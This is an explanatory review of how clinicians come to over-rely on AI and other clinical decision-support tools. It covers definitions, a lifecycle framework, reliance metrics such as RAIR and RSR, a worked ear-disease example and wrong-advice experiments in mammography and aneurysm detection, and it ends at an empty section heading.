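# Detecting overreliance on clinical AI decision support across a tool's lifecycle

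## What overreliance is and how it comes about

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. Overreliance means following that advice, or being reassured by its absence, when the tool is wrong and the clinician could have known or checked. For example, electrocardiogram machines record the heart's electrical activity as a tracing and print a computer-generated diagnosis with it. Sometimes the machine prints "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, when the tracing doesn't show it, and the doctor accepts the diagnosis even though they could have checked the tracing. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted such false readings in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm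 or prevent clots.

Decision support takes several forms. An alert interrupts a doctor who is about to prescribe a drug that interacts harmfully with another. A risk score estimates the probability that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Image-marking software, called computer-aided detection in the older literature, circles suspicious areas on a mammogram. Language models, the newest form, suggest a diagnosis or plan in prose, often in answer to a clinician's question. These forms fail in different ways. When an alert fails to fire, the clinician sees no output to question, whereas a language model nearly always produces an answer, which may be false.

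Whether following the tool is a mistake depends on whether the tool is right, which gives four combinations:

| | Clinician follows the tool | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Tool is wrong | Overreliance, if the clinician could have known or checked | Appropriate reliance |

In the lower left cell, following wrong advice counts as overreliance only if the clinician could have detected the error. If a laboratory analyser reports a false value, a risk score uses it, and nobody at the bedside can tell, a clinician who follows the score has had bad luck but has not overrelied on it.

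Overreliance can lead to a commission error, in which a clinician acts on wrong advice, such as by stopping a useful drug because of a false alert. It can also lead to an omission error, in which a clinician fails to act because the tool gave no warning. For example, a radiologist may miss a tumour that the software left unmarked. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because the record may contain no wrong output.

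Automation bias and automation complacency are mental tendencies that precede overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition is quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (a paper on hiring software), called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right. Researchers disagree on how to separate the two. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link errors that follow wrong advice to automation bias and errors that follow missing advice to complacency, whereas Mosier's definition puts both kinds of error under automation bias. In a hospital, it will often be impossible to tell the two tendencies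 apart, because the record shows what the clinician did but seldom how thoroughly they checked.

### The older reviews

Much of the theory goes back to two reviews from around 2010. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) drew on several academic fields, with health care as its main focus. According to Goddard's thesis, which reports the review at length, searches up to January 2010 returned 13,821 papers, and 74 studies qualified. About thirty came from health care and nearly as many from aviation, where researchers first discussed the effect. Most of the studies found that people performed better with decision support than without it, which is one reason overreliance is easy to miss. A tool that helps in nine cases and misleads in the tenth still raises average performance, and Goddard remarks that the harm tends to be hidden in averaged results or reported only as an incidental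 finding.

Goddard's meta-analysis pooled the four health-care studies with the highest quality scores and the most similar designs. Each compared people who saw wrong computer output with people who judged the same kind of material without it. Across the four studies, wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). In one of the three studies on electrocardiograms, by Southern, 17 of 56 residents who saw a wrong computer reading recommended urgent treatment to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who saw no reading.

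In the raw counts behind that ratio, participants made the error in 231 of 427 decisions (54%) with the wrong output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. On these figures, most of the participants who agreed with the wrong output would have made the same error without it. Counting how often clinicians agree with wrong advice therefore greatly exaggerates overreliance. Goddard regards the "negative consultation", in which a clinician switches from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, as the clearest sign of overreliance. The studies that reported such switches mostly did so in passing and without controls, so they could not be included in the pooled figure.

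The evidence behind the 26% figure is narrow in other ways too. The fourth study, by Sowan, asked nurses to find errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's drug infusions, and a computer-generated order is not quite advice. All four studies dealt with text that did not interrupt the user and counted only commission errors, so we can infer little from the figure about alerts or image marks, and nothing about omission errors. Aviation research doesn't fill the gap, because its results conflict. Goddard cites two studies by Skitka and colleagues that found more commission errors than omission errors, and one by Mosier and colleagues that found omission errors in 55% of opportunities and no commission errors.

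The other review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), tries to bring the two concepts under one theory. In their account, complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They argue that automation bias, usually treated as a flaw in decision-making like other mental shortcuts, also depends on attention, because people who defer to an aid have often not properly taken in the evidence that contradicts it. Two of their conclusions are worrying for hospitals: both effects occur in experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. However, the review covers many kinds of automated systems, and a claim as strong as "cannot be prevented" may not carry over from flight simulators to hospital wards.

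### How a clinician comes to follow a wrong output

Overreliance usually develops when a user checks a tool's output, repeatedly finds it correct, and comes to see checking as wasted effort. Goddard summarises studies, mainly from aviation, in which complacency errors rose when a system was highly but not perfectly reliable, while people with a less reliable aid sometimes did better because they kept checking. Wickens and colleagues, also working outside medicine, studied the first failure after a long run of correct outputs, which is the moment that matters most here. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same pattern in medicine, reporting that clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over.

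Direct clinical tests of this step are hard to find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closest. Radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, meant to establish the system's credibility, before wrong ones began to appear. Their accuracy then fell sharply whenever the suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that radiologists deferred to the system after a run of correct suggestions, but because they all saw the same run, it can't show how much of that deference the run caused.

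Advice can also anchor judgement. A clinician who sees "atrial fibrillation" before studying the tracing already has a hypothesis and looks for signs of it. The electrocardiogram experiments in Goddard's meta-analysis fit this account, since the computer's reading arrived together with the tracing, but they fit simple deference equally well. Overreliance can also occur without anchoring, because in negative consultations the clinician forms a judgement first and gives it up after seeing the advice. Showing the advice second may therefore reduce overreliance but cannot eliminate it.

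Clinicians may also over-rely on a tool because checking its output takes more work than accepting it. Accepting takes a click, while verifying may mean opening an old scan or going back to the patient. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study of cancer-care staff, a small number had seen colleagues click and move on, and one described reviewers who "just buy the AI's decision instead of trusting their own assessment". These accounts come from live care, but they are a few people's descriptions of others. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is most pronounced in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where the interface encourages acceptance by default. Clinicians also most want help under the first two conditions, but developers can at least change the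 interface.

Parasuraman and Manzey's theory predicts that heavy workload increases overreliance, but the clinical evidence is less clear. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), medical students prescribed with a simulated system whose alerts were sometimes wrong or missing. The students made both commission and omission errors, but harder tasks and interruptions made no difference to either. Workload may still matter, because a simulated interruption is mild compared with a night shift in an emergency department, but its effect on overreliance in prescribing is not established.

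The evidence from clinical experiments is stronger for inexperience. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM* (clinical reasoning and decision making) suggests that non-specialists may accept a recommendation uncritically because they lack confidence in the task. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most among the least experienced radiologists, though the most experienced also lost a good deal. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear infection, found that automation bias was strongest in medical students and declined steadily with years of clinical work. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that juniors also have the most to gain when the tool is right. This makes it awkward to withhold the tool from them.

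However, experience with medicine and experience with the tool can have opposite effects on reliance. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, published in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, reports that confidence in one's own decisions reduces reliance, while familiarity with a technology can make users less alert to its faults and lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts. A consultant who has practised for twenty years and used the same image-marking software for five has both kinds of experience.

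With language models, there is a further concern that fluent, assured text may make an answer look more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. This shows that confidence can rise when accuracy does not, but it doesn't show that fluency was the cause. Testing that would require giving clinicians the same wrong answer in both polished and halting form.

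All of these accounts treat deference as a lapse. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that complacency is often just the explanation that comes naturally, and that the errors may result from more complex reasoning under uncertainty, which varies with the case, the person's skill and the machine's design. In an invented example of such reasoning, a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance of a fracture on an X-ray. The software misses 5% of fractures and flags nothing on 90% of intact bones. If it flags nothing here, the chance of a fracture falls to 0.005 divided by 0.815, or about 0.6%, and sending the patient home looks sensible. In roughly six of every thousand such cases the patient will have a fracture, and the doctor's decision will look careless in hindsight.

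This calculation assumes that the software's misses are unrelated to the doctor's own. If both tend to miss the same faint fractures, the absence of a mark is much weaker evidence of a normal scan than the doctor thinks, and the doctor has no easy way to learn this from daily work. Readers can more easily catch software errors that they would not make themselves, which helps explain why some experiments find no automation bias. Goddard cites a study by Moberg in which the software's false marks mostly fell on things that would not have fooled a human reader, so readers dismissed them easily.

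### Overreliance and misuse

Human-factors researchers have long used "misuse" to mean overreliance, but for a hospital it is more useful to reserve the word for using a tool on patients or for purposes its developer did not intend. A clinician who runs an adult chest X-ray tool on a four-year-old, but examines the image carefully, has misused the tool without overrelying on it. A clinician who uses it on an adult as the instructions describe, but signs off a wrong output without opening the image, has overrelied on it.

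Misuse and overreliance require different evidence and different remedies. A hospital can find much misuse in its own records by comparing the patients the tool processed with the patients it was meant for. To find overreliance, it also needs to know what the right answer was and whether the clinician could have reached it. Blocking the tool for children can prevent misuse, but it doesn't help when a doctor has stopped looking at adult patients' images.

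A tool is likely to be wrong more often when it is used outside its intended population, but users carry over the trust they developed when using it within that population. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may confidently predict a low risk of cancer for a case unlike its training data, with no sign that anything is wrong. The busy clinician then stops considering alternatives.

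### Five stages in a tool's life

Overreliance can occur only when someone uses a tool, so the usual ways of dividing a tool's lifecycle do not suit it well. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) compares several schemes and adopts five stages: design, data management, development, implementation and maintenance. Most of these end before a clinician treats patients with the tool's help, and maintenance combines monitoring with decommissioning. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 earlier reviews, instead divides the lifecycle by closeness to live use, separating the preparations just before activation from everything after it. Five different stages work better for overreliance: before release, local introduction, routine use, update or local change, and withdrawal.

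Before release, a developer can safely show clinicians wrong outputs because the cases are old or invented. The developer also decides at this stage whether the output appears before or after clinicians make their own judgement, and whether accepting it is the default. A short experiment cannot reproduce the complacency that comes from months of use.

When a hospital introduces a tool, its users have no experience of the tool's errors. Some will distrust it and underrely on it. Others will take the hospital's purchase as proof that it works, although it may not work on local patients. El Arab and colleagues cite an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely installed risk score, that found low sensitivity, meaning that the model missed many cases. A nurse who is reassured by a low score from such a tool is at risk of an omission error. Hospitals can run a silent trial first, in which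 the software runs on real patients' data but clinicians do not see the output. This tests the tool's accuracy but cannot reveal overreliance, because clinicians cannot rely on output they do not see.

If the account from aviation holds, complacency should grow during routine use, which is also the stage researchers know least about. The reviews that El Arab and colleagues examined consistently recommended monitoring after activation, but mature evidence from systems in everyday care was sparse. A hospital at this stage may have records of thousands of decisions without knowing in which ones the tool was wrong.

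After an update or local change, a tool's past record is no longer a reliable guide to its present behaviour, but users' habits stay the same. For example, if a hospital raises an alert threshold to reduce false alarms, more sick patients will trigger no alert. A doctor who learned under the old setting that no alert meant the patient was safe will then make more omission errors without having changed anything. Drift, a gradual change in the tool's inputs, its outputs or the way people use it, can have the same effect, but there is no specific date on which anyone could have warned users.

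Clinicians' habits of relying on a tool remain after the tool and its wrong advice are withdrawn. Clinicians who are used to a prompt may keep waiting for it, and those who have lost some of their own skill will be slower to notice what the tool used to flag. A switched-off tool can also look the same on screen as one that has found nothing wrong. If a hospital retires an alert without telling the night staff, it creates the conditions for an omission error even though no software is running.

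## How overreliance is measured

Measuring overreliance requires three facts about each case: the clinician's decision before seeing the tool's advice, the advice itself, and the clinician's final decision. Researchers mark each one right or wrong against a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict. Ordinary hospital records may include the advice and the final decision, but they seldom include the first decision, and without it nobody can tell whether the advice changed the clinician's decision.

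### The reliance table

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) took this design from research on human advisers, in which a "judge" makes a decision, receives advice from an "advisor" and decides again. The initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table compares how each pattern is classified under their scheme and under an older convention based only on the advice and the final decision.

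| First decision | Tool's advice | Final decision | Outcome | Older convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | Underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Not counted | Appropriate reliance |
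| Right | Right | Wrong | Not counted | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not counted | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Not counted | Appropriate reliance |

In correct self-reliance, the clinician's initial decision is right and they keep it despite wrong advice from the tool. In overreliance, the clinician is also right at first but changes the decision to follow the wrong advice, which is Goddard's "negative consultation". In correct AI reliance, a clinician who was wrong switches to the tool's right answer, and in incorrect self-reliance, the clinician rejects that answer. The table can also capture omission errors if a tool produces output only when it finds something, because no output then counts as advice that nothing is wrong. For example, a radiologist who correctly suspects a tumour but drops the suspicion because the tool has marked nothing has overrelied.

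Two ratios summarise the four outcomes:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the clinician took the tool's advice, out of those where the clinician was initially wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the clinician kept their own decision, out of those where the clinician was initially right and the tool was wrong. The overreliance rate is 1 minus RSR. Ideally, both ratios equal 1. Neither is very informative alone, because a clinician who never changes a decision has a perfect RSR but a RAIR of zero.

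*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) reports an online experiment in which the two ratios moved in opposite directions. Forty-six lay people judged from lists of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could revise their own. They used two models, a balanced one and one trained on data with far too many dengue cases. The researchers chose the examples so that each model was right 30 times and wrong 30 times. With the dengue-heavy model, average RSR was 0.75 and average RAIR was 0.12. With the balanced model, they were 0.58 and 0.55. People were better at resisting the dengue-heavy model's errors, but they also ignored its correct diagnoses more often.

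The table leaves out every case in which the doctor's first decision and the software's advice agree. If a doctor reads a tracing as normal, the software prints "normal" and the doctor signs it off as normal, the doctor may have relied heavily on the printout or never looked at it. The first decision, the advice and the final decision would be the same either way. If the first decision and the advice agree but the final decision differs, the doctor has followed neither.

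This exclusion leaves out some overreliance, because a clinician whose first decision was wrong may still have been able to know better than to follow the tool, even though a correct first decision is good evidence of that ability. A tired doctor may misread a tracing as atrial fibrillation, see the same diagnosis on the printout and skip the second look that would have corrected the mistake. This is overreliance by the definition used here, but the ratios don't count it. The older convention does, but it also counts every case in which the clinician would have made the error anyway, and those cases made up most of the count in the studies that Goddard pooled.

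When there are more than two possible answers, the clinician and the tool can both be wrong but give different answers. The strict definitions, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out case by case, count a switch to the tool's wrong answer as overreliance only if the clinician's first answer was right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which adapts the ratios to advice from language models, also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another, so two studies can report different overreliance rates for the same behaviour.

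### Why an agreement rate is not enough

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's output. It is easy to measure because it requires neither a reference standard nor a record of what the clinician decided before seeing the output, and researchers use it widely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure distinguishes following correct advice from following incorrect advice.

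Take a yes/no task in which the tool is right in 90% of cases and a clinician working alone is right in 85%. Suppose their errors are independent, so that a case that fools one is no more likely to fool the other. In 1,000 cases the results are:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 765 | 85 |
| Clinician wrong | 135 | 15 |

The clinician and the tool agree in 780 of the 1,000 cases (78%) before the clinician sees the tool's advice. If the clinician then accepts every output, agreement rises to 100% and accuracy to 90%, five points higher than the clinician's accuracy alone. But the clinician also follows all 100 wrong outputs, including 85 in cases the clinician would have gotten right without the tool.

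An agreement rate between these extremes is even less informative. The tool is right in 135 of the 220 disagreements, and the clinician is right in the other 85. Two clinicians who each accept the tool's answer in 110 of these cases would have the same agreement rate. But one could accept it only when it is right, while the other accepts it in all 85 cases where it is wrong and in 25 where it is right.

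| Clinician | Agreement with tool | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 78% | 85% | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Gives way in 110 cases, well chosen | 89% | 96% | 0.81 | 1 |
| Gives way in 110 cases, badly chosen | 89% | 79% | 0.19 | 0 |

Two clinicians with the same 89% agreement rate differ by 17 points in accuracy, and the tool has made one of them less accurate than when working alone. A hospital that tracked only agreement rates would miss this difference.

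The hospital also cannot treat 78% agreement as the level that independent judgement would produce, because that figure assumes the clinician's errors are unrelated to the tool's. If the clinician, working alone, missed all 100 cases that the tool gets wrong and 50 others, the two would agree in 95% of cases without any reliance. Logs are still useful for tracking the agreement rate over time, since a change may be a reason to look closer.

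A rule for how much acceptance is too much doesn't settle whether a clinician is overreliant, because such rules conflict. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, lists three. Acceptance is excessive if it exceeds the tool's accuracy, if people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, or if they accept more of the wrong suggestions that would replace a right answer than of the right suggestions that would correct a wrong one. The clinician who accepts everything breaks only the first rule. The clinician who chooses badly passes the first rule, because an 89% acceptance rate is below the tool's 90% accuracy, but breaks the other two.

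Whether it is a mistake to accept all of a tool's advice depends on what the clinician can tell when deciding. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can pick out, from systematic ones, which follow a pattern that a person might learn. If all of a tool's errors are random, the best policy when clinician and tool disagree is to always follow whichever is right more often. In the example, that is the tool, which is right in 61% of disagreements.

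*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this point. It measures reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and defines overreliance as reliance above the level an ideally rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. If nothing in the case shows whether the AI or the clinician is right, the rational level in the example is 100%, so a clinician who accepts every AI answer does not overrely. If the case always shows who is right, the rational level is 61%, and accepting every answer lowers accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

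The framework also splits the loss in two. Reliance loss comes from giving way to the tool too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from giving way in the wrong cases. Suppose each case contains enough information to show who is right, so that perfect choices would bring accuracy to 98.5%. The clinician who chose badly then loses 2.5 points by giving way in half of the disagreements instead of 61% of them, and 17 points by choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues would say that this clinician *under*relies, because they gave way too seldom, even though they followed every wrong output. The case-by-case definition is more helpful for patient safety, but the split does indicate a remedy. Telling this clinician to trust the tool less would do little good, because they need to get better at recognising which outputs to doubt.

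The framework can also weight errors by their consequences, which the two ratios can't do. RSR counts a missed cancer and a needless second scan as one error each.

### A worked example: diagnosing ear disease

Few clinical studies publish enough counts to fill in the table. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. In this reader study from Asan Medical Center in Seoul, three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 still images of eardrums as chronic middle-ear infection, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order with the software's answer on screen. The software was right on 95 of the 100.

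Across 1,300 pairs of diagnoses, accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, with 384 wrong answers corrected and 46 right answers turned wrong. The counts for agreement show that 46 is not the number of times the software misled somebody.

The first diagnosis differed from the software's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. In 395 of these, the second diagnosis matched the software's, which Yi and colleagues count as acceptance, and 379 of those second diagnoses were right. Of the 46 answers that went from right to wrong, only 13 came from the 499 disagreements. In the other 33, the software had given the same correct answer as the clinician's first diagnosis, so the clinician changed to a wrong answer despite correct advice. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to ordinary variation in how the same person reads the same image three months apart.

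Overreliance can therefore explain at most 13 of the 46, and some of those may be due to chance. Clinicians abandoned a correct first answer about 4% of the time even when the software agreed with it. If they did so equally often when the software was wrong, one or two of the 13 would have occurred without its influence. Some of the 13 may also have ended in a third diagnosis, different from both the clinician's first answer and the software's suggestion.

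Wrong advice was accepted 16 times (395 minus 379). That is three more than 13, so at least three of these must have been moves from one wrong diagnosis to another. Professors accepted wrong advice only twice, so it can explain at most two of the 15 correct diagnoses they changed to wrong ones. Yi and colleagues suggest that professors who made such changes after seeing the software may have shown automation bias, but unsteady reading is a likelier explanation for most of the changes.

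The paper doesn't report RAIR or RSR, but both can be estimated closely from its counts. The software was wrong on five images, which led to 65 assessments with wrong advice. The clinician's initial answer was right in 41 to 46 of these, and the clinician abandoned it in 13. RSR is therefore between 0.68 and 0.72, and RAIR is about 0.85. The 13 cases are 1% of all assessments but roughly 30% of those in which overreliance could have been observed. Both percentages are correct, so a developer might quote the lower one and a critic the higher.

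Underreliance was the bigger problem in this study. Clinicians rejected the software's answer 104 times and were right in 33 of those cases. Junior residents were right in 8 of their 48 rejections. If everyone had always accepted the software's answer, accuracy would have been 95%.

The study's design limits what these figures can show. Everyone read the images without the software first, so practice and memory may account for part of the improvement, and some people counted as accepting the software's answer might have changed their minds without it. A comparison group that read the images twice without help would have shown how many. The reference standard was the agreement of two ear specialists, and the researchers dropped every image on which the two disagreed. That removed the ambiguous images, on which clinicians have most reason to rely on software. The median reading took three seconds,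 and none of the readings took place in live care.

### Combining the outcomes in one score

Developers and regulators would find a single number convenient. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, a paper presented at the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference in 2026, offer one called Appropriate Reliance. It uses all eight patterns:

Appropriate Reliance = (correct AI reliance + correct self-reliance + cases where the clinician ends right after both began wrong + cases where both are wrong throughout and the clinician's confidence falls + cases where both are right throughout and confidence rises) ÷ all cases

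Measuring changes in confidence is an attempt to recover information from the cases that Schemmer and colleagues exclude. If a clinician and a tool agree on a correct answer and the clinician becomes more confident in it, the advice presumably had some effect.

The three researchers applied the score to six simulations with over 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms and three kinds of endoscopy image or video. The professionals recorded a diagnosis and their confidence, saw the AI's opinion and then decided again. The AI was 78% or 80% accurate in the studies for which the paper states its accuracy. The pooled score was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.33), and scores ranged from 0.17 for electrocardiograms to 0.39 for spinal X-rays. On the paper's rating scale, a score below 0.2 is "insufficient", 0.2 to 0.3 is "poor" and 0.6 or more is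 "excellent".

The score depends heavily on clinicians' confidence ratings, so a score of 0.28 doesn't mean that they relied wrongly in 72% of cases. When clinician and tool are both right and the clinician's confidence stays the same, the case counts in the denominator but not the numerator. This happens, for example, when a radiologist is already certain of an obvious fracture and can't become more certain. In the 1,000-case example, a clinician who resolved every disagreement correctly would be right 98.5% of the time. They would score 0.22, or "poor", if their confidence never changed, and 0.985 if it rose in all 765 cases where both were right. A hospital that set a pass mark by the published bands could therefore fail a team that uses its tool well.

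The separate counts in the same paper are more useful. When clinicians started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer much more often than they switched. The paper's text and its summary table give different pooled values, but by either one the odds of switching were less than a quarter of the odds of keeping the right answer. When clinicians started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they kept their answer more often than they took the advice in every study except the one on spinal X-rays, though in two of the others the difference could have been due to chance. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that underreliance is more common than overreliance, which in their view challenges the usual focus on overreliance. That may be true when the AI gives a second opinion after a clinician has committed to a diagnosis, but the finding doesn't carry over to a tool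 whose output appears first, because writing down an answer may itself make people stick to it.

Other combined scores can hide a lack of progress on overreliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides the acceptance rate for right advice by the acceptance rate for wrong advice. A clinician who accepts 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice scores 3, and so does one who accepts 30% and 10%, though the first accepts wrong advice three times as often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised an overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that used examples increased RAIR but reduced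 RSR, so a developer who reported only RAIR could describe them as a success.

### Do staged measures describe real work?

All the ratios above come from staged studies, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that even when the participants are clinicians, studies that ask them to accept or reject a recommendation assume a picture of clinical work that is often false.

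Part of their objection is that reliance can be partial or indirect. A doctor may follow only part of a treatment recommendation, or may have an idea that the recommendation prompted but didn't contain. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, raise a related difficulty with language models, whose answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a model names the right infection but the wrong dose, and the doctor accepts both, the table has no row for the case. An evaluator can score diagnosis and dose separately, but has to decide beforehand how to divide the answer.

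Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that a tool may be used differently in the clinic than in the study. An alert that reaches a doctor after the order has gone in may have no influence, even if it was persuasive in the laboratory. The tool's task is also usually only part of the clinician's. Experiments in which wrong advice "misleads" doctors stop at the diagnosis, but in practice the same advice might lead to a further test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. Finally, clinicians use tools in ways that reliance scores don't record, such as showing a tool's explanation to a patient or a colleague.

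The point about further tests is persuasive for false alarms but much weaker for false reassurance. A wrong report of a possible tumour may lead to a scan that rules it out, but clinicians usually stop looking after a wrong report of "normal". Staged studies may therefore overstate the harm of some commission errors without overstating the harm of omission errors. The objection also applies less to reading an electrocardiogram with a printed diagnosis, which closely resembles the tasks used in the experiments, than to planning a week of intensive care.

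*Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper that draws on its authors' experience and earlier studies. It doesn't compare the same clinicians' reliance in an experiment and on the ward, so it can't show whether experiments overestimate or underestimate overreliance. The paper supports keeping the measures, but recommends that researchers first decide which behaviour matters and then build the most realistic setting they can to observe it. In radiology, that could mean having doctors write a free-text report, as they would for a real patient, instead of ticking a box to accept a diagnosis. The paper also recommends judging a tool by its effect on the clinician's later tasks and final goals, and simulating conversations with patients and within care teams. It warns against applying results from a tool in one role to a tool in another, for example from one that acts as a colleague to one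 that acts as an alarm.

In realistic settings, it is harder to record what a doctor would decide before seeing the AI's advice. A ward alert arrives while the doctor is still thinking, and asking for a written opinion beforehand changes the work being studied. Case review and planted errors can partly solve this problem in live care.

Even a first decision made without the tool on screen may not be independent of it. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, people who worked with the dengue-heavy model gradually diagnosed more dengue in their first answers, before they had seen its advice on the case. Once someone has absorbed a tool's habitual error, their first decision matches the advice, and the reliance table excludes the case. The participants were lay people in a single online session, so the result may not hold for doctors. If it does happen to doctors over months of use,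 measured overreliance would fall as the tool's influence grew.

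## Experiments with wrong advice in imaging and treatment decisions

Researchers can observe overreliance directly by deliberately giving clinicians some wrong advice. They collect old or invented cases with known answers and attach an AI output to each one, making some of the outputs wrong without telling the participants which. They then compare the clinicians' accuracy when the advice is wrong with their accuracy when it is right, or when they have no advice.

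An experiment can separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice only if clinicians also judge the cases unaided. Suppose radiologists would read 60% of a set of scans correctly on their own, 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. Their accuracy is 60 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 40 points of that gap are harm from the wrong advice. The other 20 points are the improvement from right advice over reading unaided.

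### Wrong suggestions on scans

The best-known experiment dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard grades for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A suggested category came with each mammogram. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. After the opening run of ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group put in the right category:

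| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, and experience made a difference only when it was wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group, who averaged over 15 years of experience according to Inside Precision Medicine, chose the wrong category more than half the time. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reported that the inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings, which fits the suggestion that people defer when they doubt their own ability.

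Nobody read the mammograms unaided, so the differences in the table combine the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. Radiologists often disagree about BI-RADS categories, so their unaided accuracy may have been well below 80%.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

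Some of the drop among Dratsch's most experienced radiologists may therefore have come from losing helpful advice, although there were too few readers to show that experts are immune. A higher rating also indicates only suspicion, and some of the inexperienced readers who gave one might not have gone on to diagnose an aneurysm.

### Biased predictions and their explanations

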